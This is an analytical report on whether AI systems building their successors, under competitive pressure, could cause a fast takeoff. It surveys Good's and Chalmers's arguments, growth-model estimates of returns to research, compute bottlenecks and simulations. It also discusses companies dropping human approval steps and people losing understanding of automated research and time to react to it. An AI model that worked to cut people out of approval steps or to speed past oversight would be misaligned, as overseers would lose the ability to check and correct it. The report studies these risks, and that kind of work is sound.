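# Whether AI systems that design their successors under competition could cause a fast takeoff

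## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop artificial intelligence now use AI systems to help build the next ones. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside these companies. The systems also run experiments and grade results. A successor chain is a sequence in which each system does part or all of the work of building the next. Since the 1960s, researchers have wondered whether such a chain could speed itself up enough to cause a takeoff, in which AI passes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it in months instead of decades.

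The companies also compete. At several points in the building of a model, work stops until a person allows it to go on. These human approval steps take time, and a company that waits while its rivals press ahead may fall behind. Competitive pressure is the loss that a company, or a state, expects from being slower than its rivals. Put the chain and the competition together and the result is a worry with three parts:

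- A successor chain can accelerate AI progress.
- Competition leads companies to drop human approval steps.
- The acceleration and the missing approvals together make a takeoff faster and harder to control.

Each part can be true while the others are false. A developer with no rivals could run an accelerating chain and still have a person approve every step. Competition could lead companies to drop approvals from a chain whose gains are shrinking, which would leave people with less control over a process that still wouldn't be fast. Even if chains accelerate and companies drop approvals, dropping them may add little speed, though the loss of control could still be serious. If a round of development takes four months and three days of that is spent waiting for people, removing the wait saves under 3% of the time.

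"Harder to control" covers two losses. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes between people understanding less of a research process that machines carry out and having less time to react to its results. A slow chain could still reduce people's understanding, and a fast one could leave them too little time to react even if they understood it fully.

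### Good's argument and the premise it leaves open

The classic statement of the chain comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Many quotations leave out this condition, but a book excerpt on Bookmate includes it.

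The argument gives a reason to think that each machine can improve on its maker, but not that the improvements stay large. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument premise by premise and named the missing assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the twenty-fifth generation is nearly eleven times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, as in Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail, each machine still improves on the last, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the starting point.

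Chalmers saw two other ways for the thesis to fail. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. But the argument can survive with less than the full thesis. The gains need to hold up only for long enough, perhaps a hundred steps, and only in some class of systems that people can build. The argument does not need general intelligence either. Any capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, is enough, provided that the abilities people care about rise with it. This looser version is the one that fits today's chains, whose members write code and run experiments. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the whole idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Growth models turn the disputed premise into a quantity, the returns to research effort, which researchers can try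 to estimate.

Chalmers also qualified every premise with the words "absent defeaters", meaning anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention. A manager who refuses to launch the next training run is a defeater. Chalmers thought that nothing internal to AI could rule defeaters out, and he set them aside. They are half of the question for a chain of systems designing their successors under competition. Good (1962) described a version that still involved people, who would teach a machine its own construction and then ask it to design a larger and more economical one. His famous 1965 passage has no human step between one machine and the next.

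### One trip round the loop

In practice a successor chain runs through an organisation, and it is easier to see where people come in if one follows a single idea round. Take a team that wants its company's next model to recover better from its own mistakes in long programming jobs. (The example is invented, the stages are not.)

Somebody has to decide which research ideas are worth pursuing. Toner and colleagues treat this choice as part of research scientists' work, along with allocating compute, the hardware and running time used to train models, run them and test ideas. *When AI builds itself*, an account of AI-assisted work inside Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also reports that people largely choose the problems. These decisions are an approval step even where nobody calls them one, because an idea without compute goes no further.

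The next step is to design an experiment, which means choosing a hypothesis, a small model to test it on, and a measure of success. An AI system can propose an experiment and write the code for it. A reviewer then checks the code for bugs and security flaws before it is merged into the company's shared code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes, and human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

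AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own, can then run the experiment's code, watch for crashes and try again. After that, somebody has to judge whether the gain is real and whether it would hold in a much larger model. Machines already do much of the routine judging. Toner and colleagues describe researchers using language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. Anthropic thinks people are better, for now, at deciding which findings to trust and when to give up on an approach.

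The company uses the ideas that survive to train a new model. A large run can last three months or more and ties up expensive hardware, so its launch is a natural point for a person to approve or reject it. The company then tests what the model can do and whether it behaves safely. It deploys the model internally, often before the public can use it, and the new model starts writing code and running experiments for its own successor, which completes the loop. Outsiders can see little of how companies make the decision to deploy internally. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring reports on it, since existing disclosure rules either cover internal research use poorly or do not specify what companies must measure.

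The generation time is the time it takes to get from one system to the improved system that does the next round of work. It can be shorter than a full training run, because a company can train the same model further after the main run, or improve the software around it, and use the result almost at once. Better chips require manufacturing and construction that typically take years, so much of the discussion concerns a software intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff that comes from better algorithms, data and code alone.

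Approval steps differ considerably in how much they delay work and what they protect. Code review imposes many small delays, while permission to launch a training run or deploy a model imposes one delay and covers a far larger decision. A step can also remain formally required after it has stopped being an effective check. If the person who approves a deployment reads only a summary written by an AI system, the approval is about as reliable as the summary.

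### Fast, slow, continuous and discontinuous

Neither the start nor the end of a takeoff is sharply defined. Chalmers marks the end with a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison conveys the idea but doesn't specify how to measure the gap.

"Fast" and "slow" takeoff have been defined in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in the book *Superintelligence* (2014): minutes to days is fast, months or years moderate, and decades or centuries slow. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, by the research group AI Impacts, sets these definitions beside a test that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2018. On Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The test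 concerns the shape of growth and hardly depends on the takeoff's total duration. When AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to the distant past, it found that world output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled over any earlier 4,000-year period. That doubling counts as a fast takeoff by this ratio, even though it took a thousand years.

Chan and colleagues define a fast takeoff in a way that is closer to the practical worry, as one in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive in months or less. This definition includes an eight-month transition, which would be "moderate" in Bostrom's scheme.

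Whether progress is continuous is a separate question. Progress is discontinuous if capability jumps, for example when one new insight turns a mediocre machine researcher directly into a superb one. It is continuous if slightly weaker systems come before each stronger one. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares continuous progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though each point is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

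To illustrate the same point with invented numbers, suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Capability never jumps, but doublings eleven to fifteen take a little more than four months in total, compared with five years at the original pace. If this pattern continued forever, capability would double infinitely many times in the first sixty months and become infinite at the end of them. This is called singular growth. It is a property of the equation, not a forecast, because a real chain of AI systems would run into physical limits, as Chalmers notes of a similar calculation.

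"Slow takeoff" is therefore a poor name for gradual acceleration. Astral Codex Ten points out that a gradual takeoff is in one sense quicker than a sudden one, because early systems already speed up research a little and progress is further along at every point. Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast can also depend on what is measured. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily but makes up a small part of the economy until shortly before it transforms everything, so takeoff is slow in technology but fast in economic output.

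The difference matters to the people who approve each step because continuous progress gives them weaker systems to learn from, although a fast takeoff may leave them very little time to learn. After a discontinuity, their experience comes from systems quite unlike the one they are evaluating.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

"Recursive self-improvement" is the most common term, but people mean different things by it. Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sorted current usage into three groups. Some writers apply it to any feedback from AI's capabilities to its further improvement. Others require feedback strong enough for super-exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising. A third group reserves it for full autonomy. This group includes Anthropic, which defines it as a system designing and developing its own successor without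 people.

A case can meet one of these definitions without meeting all of them. If AI writes a company's code while people choose every question, and progress is faster than before but steady, the company has recursive self-improvement only in the sense of any feedback. A chain with no people in it whose gains shrink each round is autonomous but not explosive. Growth could also become super-exponential while people still approve every training run. So a headline that recursive self-improvement "has begun" may mean only that programmers are using a good tool, or it may mean that people are no longer involved at all.

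The term "recursive self-improvement" has been used in several senses. The early uses surveyed in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) mostly concern a single program that understands and modifies itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this vocabulary developed, has a narrower definition, under which the system must improve its own ability to make improvements. Otherwise it may just produce improvements at a steady pace. Jack Clark of Anthropic has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous designer, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of the laboratories. The METR researchers decided not to use the term in a technical sense and ask instead how strong the feedback is. That seems the better approach. Where this report has to use the term, it means AI contributing to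 the improvement of AI, and the strength and autonomy of that contribution are stated separately.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No one has observed a fast takeoff, so the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Growth models show what would follow from an assumed relationship between research effort, compute and AI progress, but they cannot show that the relationship holds. Similarly, models of competition can show when a company would gain by skipping an approval, but not whether companies actually do so.

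Controlled experiments are better at showing cause and effect, because the experimenter can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. But Toner and colleagues note that tests tend to use tasks with clear instructions and easy marking, while much real research is "messy". Measurements from inside AI companies capture the real work, but the companies choose what to release, and usage figures lag behind capability. Many of these figures measure uplift, which is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Uplift can be large while overall AI progress speeds up far less, for instance if everyone is waiting for the same hardware.

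The record of approval steps shows what people did when they were busy and the machine was usually right. It comes from systems weaker than the ones at issue, and from companies that disclose it unevenly. Experts can weigh considerations that no model includes, but their judgement has little track record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibrating the people who make new ones, and that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. They advise using forecasts to structure scenarios. Scenarios and exercises can show how acceleration and competition might interact, and where a plan breaks, but not how likely any of it is.

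More data may not settle the dispute in time. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, people who expected rapid progress could treat each bottleneck as a temporary fault in the tools, while people who expected a plateau could treat each newly automated task as one of the easy ones. Data on the hardest tasks, setting a research direction and leading a whole programme of work, would best distinguish the two views, but Toner and colleagues warn that it may stay scarce until shortly before full automation.

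## Growth models: when a chain of AI developers speeds up

Growth models replace Chalmers's proportionality thesis with the question of whether improvements in AI software add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. This is easier to measure.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The standard model borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how an economy's technology grows:

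dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda) is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas get to find as technology advances. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers would improve technology by the same percentage every year. With β above zero, that percentage shrinks as technology advances.

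So if the number of researchers is fixed, growth slows. Jones argued that real economies have kept growing because the population, and with it the number of researchers, has kept growing too.

To apply the equation to a successor chain, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given amount of compute yields. Suppose also that AI systems do all of the research. The number of researchers is then the number of AI copies that the company can run, which depends on its compute, C, and on the efficiency of the software:

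L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the same steps. The model assumes that compute stays fixed, so everything now depends on the power to which A is raised, p = 1 + λ − β. If p is exactly 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate. If p is below 1, the rate falls over time, and if p is above 1, it rises, and the equation produces singular growth. Since p exceeds 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, the condition for acceleration is that the ratio λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. (Ord uses the letter r for the power called p here. The two agree at 1 but not elsewhere: with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2.)

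The ratio r also describes research done by people. Suppose that the number of human researchers and the efficiency of software have both grown at steady rates. In Jones's equation, this requires the extra researchers to exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. The ratio r, or λ/β, is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r was above 1 when humans did the research, each doubling of effort produced more than one doubling of efficiency. Once efficiency gains themselves supply the researchers, each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, which leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency.

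### A worked example

This example assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes twelve months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before it.

| | β = 0.4, so r = 1.5 | β = 0.8, so r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Sixth doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
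| Eleventh doubling | 3 months | 48 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 20 years |

At a constant pace the ten doublings would take ten years, so a modest difference in how quickly ideas run out determines whether a chain speeds up or slows down. Even in the accelerating column, after nearly six years and a thousandfold gain in efficiency, progress is only four times as fast as at the start. An r above 1 makes a fully automated chain accelerate, but a fast takeoff also needs a high starting speed, a wide gap between λ and β, or both.

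Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes an ever larger workforce of AI researchers that never become more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The equation makes A infinite at a finite date partly because it uses a simple power of A. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A) instead, growth is still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Evidence of acceleration alone therefore wouldn't show that growth is singular, even in the mathematical sense.

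### Estimates of r

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson and Eth, 2025) compares how fast software improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how fast the number of human researchers grew. It concludes that software probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which compares published estimates, gives their range as 1 to 4.

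In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) made new estimates of r for three subfields of AI. They measured research effort by counting each subfield's published papers in the OpenAlex database, and measured output using existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models (1.07 to 3.21) lies entirely above 1. The others are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error.

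Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that these data are weak. A count of language papers leaves out work from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models took from computer vision. The output data consist of one average growth rate per subfield, so nobody can check whether progress sped up when effort did. Computer chess has much better output data because chess programs have been rated for decades. The estimate for chess in Tadepalli's comparison is 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but a central estimate below 1 in the field with better data counts slightly against acceleration.

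Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort without relying on papers, using OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 onwards, weighted by their shares of the research budget. Effort measured this way grew at about the same rate as software efficiency, which implies an r just under 1. Unlike the paper-based measure, this one leaves out the academic research that OpenAI drew on. Academic effort probably grew more slowly, so including it would raise r.

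The speed of acceleration is even less certain than its direction. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's three sets of central estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. From that starting pace, they calculated that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if r did not fall and no other bottleneck appeared. However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of what duplicated effort would cause. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more trustworthy than either exponent. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years.

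### Adjusting r for a world without more compute

All the historical estimates come from years in which researchers had more compute every year. In a software intelligence explosion they wouldn't, or not much more. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from an estimate for computer vision and adjusted it for this and four other differences:

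| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

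The final figure is close to the starting one only because large upward and downward corrections happen to cancel out. Several of the corrections are informed guesses, so Davidson and Houlden give r a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The correction for compute is the most contentious. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter at that step. In Ho and Whitfill's baseline case, compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort, so holding it fixed cuts r by two-thirds and puts all of their estimates below 1. Applying that larger cut in the table, with the other steps unchanged, would lower the final figure to about 0.5, and a chain with that r slows down after any initial jump. The direct evidence is inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

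The estimates have other biases. Chan and colleagues point out that some apparent software gains were possible only because compute was growing, which would make the estimates too high. Most also leave out improvements made after the main training run, which would make the estimates too low. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, although the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how much compute the AI needs to run.

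The equation also has a more basic problem. Researchers have tested it mainly in economies where inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year, and it puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. With enough researchers, it predicts any amount of progress in five minutes, but in reality some experiments have to finish before others can start.

### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to simulate how much progress an automated chain could make in a short time. The simulation begins when a company deploys AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but progress speeds up by much less. In a simple version of their model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up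 by 5.5. Speed helps more because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anybody's work. Together they give a factor of about 15. After comparing this with interviews and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden chose a median speed-up of 8, with a range of 2 to 32.

From there the simulation proceeds one doubling of software efficiency at a time. After each doubling, r determines how long the next one takes, then falls a little. It reaches zero at a ceiling where no further improvement is possible. They place the ceiling between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the starting point and call it the most uncertain parameter. They ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress fit into one year or less in about 60% of runs, and into four months or less in about 40%. At least ten years fit into one year in about 20% of runs, and into four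 months in about 10%.

"Years of progress" here means progress at recent rates from software and compute combined. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so a chain with fixed compute has to produce six years of software progress to achieve three years overall. At the median starting speed, eight times the recent pace, a year of steady work yields eight years of software progress, or four years overall. Three years of progress in one year therefore doesn't require acceleration, but it does require a big enough jump at the start and an r high enough that progress doesn't slow down too soon. Ten years in one is much harder, and generally requires r to stay high and the ceiling to be far away.

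The two researchers say that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted". They put more weight on the rough conclusion that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast, and possibly more than ten times, but not thirty times unless someone discovers a radically new approach to AI. These results are conservative in one respect, because they hold compute fixed, while a real company would probably keep adding chips.

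The simulated scenario assumes that nobody pauses to understand a new system, check that it is safe or assess legal risk. The percentages therefore indicate how fast a company might go once it has fully automated its research and dropped its approval steps. Davidson and Houlden ran no matching simulation with the steps left in, so we can't tell from the results how much of the speed comes from dropping them. The results do suggest why companies would be more tempted to drop these steps as progress speeds up. At eight times the recent pace, a three-week wait for approval delays as much software progress as was recently made in nearly six months.

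### Cheaper researchers and better ones

In the standard model, enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's early GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from progress in efficiency (how much research a unit of compute yields on the tasks AI can already do).

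Sustained acceleration requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for its own tasks, but the tasks that only people can do still hold up the project. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the company has to spread the same computing power across them, so the automated workforce never grows. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and the lower of the two determines whether the chain accelerates.

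Software efficiency grew slightly faster than the staff of the leading companies, which gives a return on efficiency of 1.07, similar to the estimates above. Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Under Tadepalli's assumptions about how research work divides into short and long tasks, with each doubling AI can take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The return on capability is 3.45, counting only the part of this growth that comes from software.

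Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95% intervals are wide, at 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. When Tadepalli drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli cautions against treating this share as the probability of an explosion, and it depends heavily on the choice of published estimates. The fastest estimate of efficiency growth would make the efficiency return about 1.4, and the slowest would make it about 0.1.

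The more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. In this model, the constraint is more likely to be how fast AI becomes cheaper to run than how fast it becomes able to do new things, which is what people usually worry about. However, the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. It also assumes that people still do some tasks at every stage, so it can't describe a chain with no people in it.

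### Loops through chips, money and other companies

AI systems can improve AI by developing better software, helping to design better chips, and earning money that pays for more chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of these feedback loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The software loop is the quickest of the three.

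The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one research sector help the others and higher output pays for further research. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to singular growth within six years.

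In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same economists find that explosive growth requires AI to do only 13% of tasks if automation spreads equally through every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards the threshold for explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished unusually slowly.

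The 13% threshold is surprisingly low, and it depends on the assumption that abundant AI work on some tasks can compensate for scarce human work on others. If the human tasks are a bottleneck instead, the effect of automation fades unless AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. An economy just above the threshold might also need many decades to reach very fast growth. The model is therefore a reason not to dismiss explosive growth when only part of the economy is automated, but it provides little evidence about whether a takeoff would take months.

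A loop can also run through several companies. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models research groups whose improvements spread to one another through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements there and 0.4 at its rival. Alone, each company's progress would slow, because 0.7 is less than 1. Together, they produce 1.1 new improvements for each old one, so progress accelerates. A regulator who checked each company separately could find that neither can sustain acceleration alone and miss that the industry as a whole can.

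In Burtsev's model, the strength of the loop depends on the fraction of potential gains that survives the whole process from research idea to working successor, including any approval steps. A step that rejects or loses enough improvements can bring the loop below the threshold, while one that only delays them lengthens the generation time, which slows the chain without moving it across the threshold. The fraction can be high even with people in the process, provided that they review and use AI's contributions efficiently.

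### Is the chain already strong enough?

Most of these models start from full automation, which hasn't happened yet. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define self-sustaining acceleration, a concept that applies at any level of automation, as a state in which AI systems can accelerate AI progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues regard this as a necessary condition for a software-driven explosion as they define it.

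For a chain of AI developers to speed up, the combined strength of three links must exceed 1. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and more research improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that doubling research effort doubles software efficiency, since both have recently tripled each year. To reach the threshold of 1, those 4.5 points must double research productivity, or raise it by about 15% per point.

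Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has been worth about 9% since coding agents arrived. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research productivity by roughly half, which is substantial but not enough to sustain acceleration. But the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising.

The gap between 9% and 15% is not very reassuring, because the threshold is uncertain. Estimates of how fast software efficiency improves across the whole process of building a model range from about threefold to tenfold a year. With the tenfold figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, which the chain has already passed. Other data imply a higher threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that research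 effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Crossing the threshold also wouldn't guarantee a takeoff in everything that matters. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The chain can speed up with only the narrow kind. AI could become extraordinarily good at tuning its own code, where a computer can quickly check the result, while improving much more slowly at work that depends on scarce data or slow feedback from the world.

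Even narrow acceleration may come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that stage almost free, the total cost would fall by no more than half. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other stage too.

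## What could slow the chain: compute, hard tasks and time per generation

A fully automated chain with r above 1 accelerates only if it has enough of everything besides research labour. AI research also needs compute for experiments, training data and time, and some of the work still needs people. A shortage of any of these could slow the chain or stop it from accelerating.

### Compute

A company with a million automated researchers would still need compute to test their ideas. How much the extra researchers speed up progress depends partly on whether more thinking can replace more testing. Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Bakers and ovens are complements, because in a bakery with one oven, hiring more than a few bakers doesn't produce more bread. Automated researchers might get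 more out of the same compute by designing better experiments, stopping failures early or testing on small models. But if an idea can only be tested in a huge training run, they would still have to wait for the compute to run it.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a company with a σ of 2 raises its compute per researcher by about 20%, and one with a σ of 0.5 by about 5%. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements. Whitfill and Wu put σ into Jones's equation by replacing the number of researchers with a measure of research effort, F:

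F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is human and AI labour together, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, F has a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift. In the notation used for the growth models, the conditions for explosive growth on fixed compute are:

| Compute and labour | Condition for explosive growth |
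|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Borderline (σ equal to 1) | r above 1/(1−γ) |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

In the borderline case, where σ is 1, compute's share of research effort (γ) reduces r by the same proportion. If that share is two-thirds, r has to exceed 3 for an explosion to occur. The condition is even stricter when σ is below 1, meaning that compute and research labor are complements. If it held, a fixed team of people could produce explosive growth without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. A σ below 1 therefore more or less rules out a software intelligence explosion that continues indefinitely, although there could still be a lot of progress before the ceiling takes effect.

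The paper estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff between 2014 and 2024 as the prices of the two changed. It makes one estimate using raw compute and another using the number of experiments the size of the company's largest training runs that its research compute could run. Better software doesn't raise that number, because it makes the experiments and the largest runs more efficient by the same factor.

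The first version gives a σ of 2.58, which means compute and labour are strong substitutes. The second gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of frontier-sized experiments also grows.

Both answers come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. If the relevant price is that of a frontier-sized experiment, companies spent a growing share on something that was becoming more expensive, as they would if compute and labor were complements.

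The data can't settle which version is right, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information, a news site, had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed much. The one-third figure is itself in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs, though this estimate may define research differently from The Information's figure.

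Dropping years or companies from the sample doesn't change the contrast between the two versions. But calculating compute prices another way lowers the first, optimistic estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to imply a ceiling.

How much a ceiling matters depends on its height. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the fastest possible software progress with fixed compute and unlimited research labour, giving the two inputs equal weight. In terms of σ, the results are:

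| σ | Fastest possible progress, relative to today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 100 times |
| 0.91 | 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

By the same arithmetic, a σ of 0.89 would allow progress to become roughly 300 times as fast, so a chain could go a very long way before limited compute slowed it. The sceptical case relies on lower values from other industries. Estimates for labour and physical capital run from about 0.45 to 0.87, and one for American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research resembled manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast.

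Forethought gives several reasons to doubt the comparison. The industrial estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. The median guess among eight AI researchers surveyed was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone doing research at a company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. Forethought also argues that a company needs only one way to improve AI that isn't limited by compute.

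Forethought guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, the bottleneck makes little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought based this guess on conversations with researchers and on thinking through what abundant labour could do, so it is much less certain than it looks in the table. Forethought accounts for this uncertainty in its overall estimate, which gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

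Forethought also makes a historical argument against the frontier-experiments version. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ near zero, but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers and the total compute for smaller experiments were both growing quickly.

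Limited compute would cause another problem even if small experiments were perfectly informative, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such algorithms may account for much of the measured gain in software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that algorithms for the main training run improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

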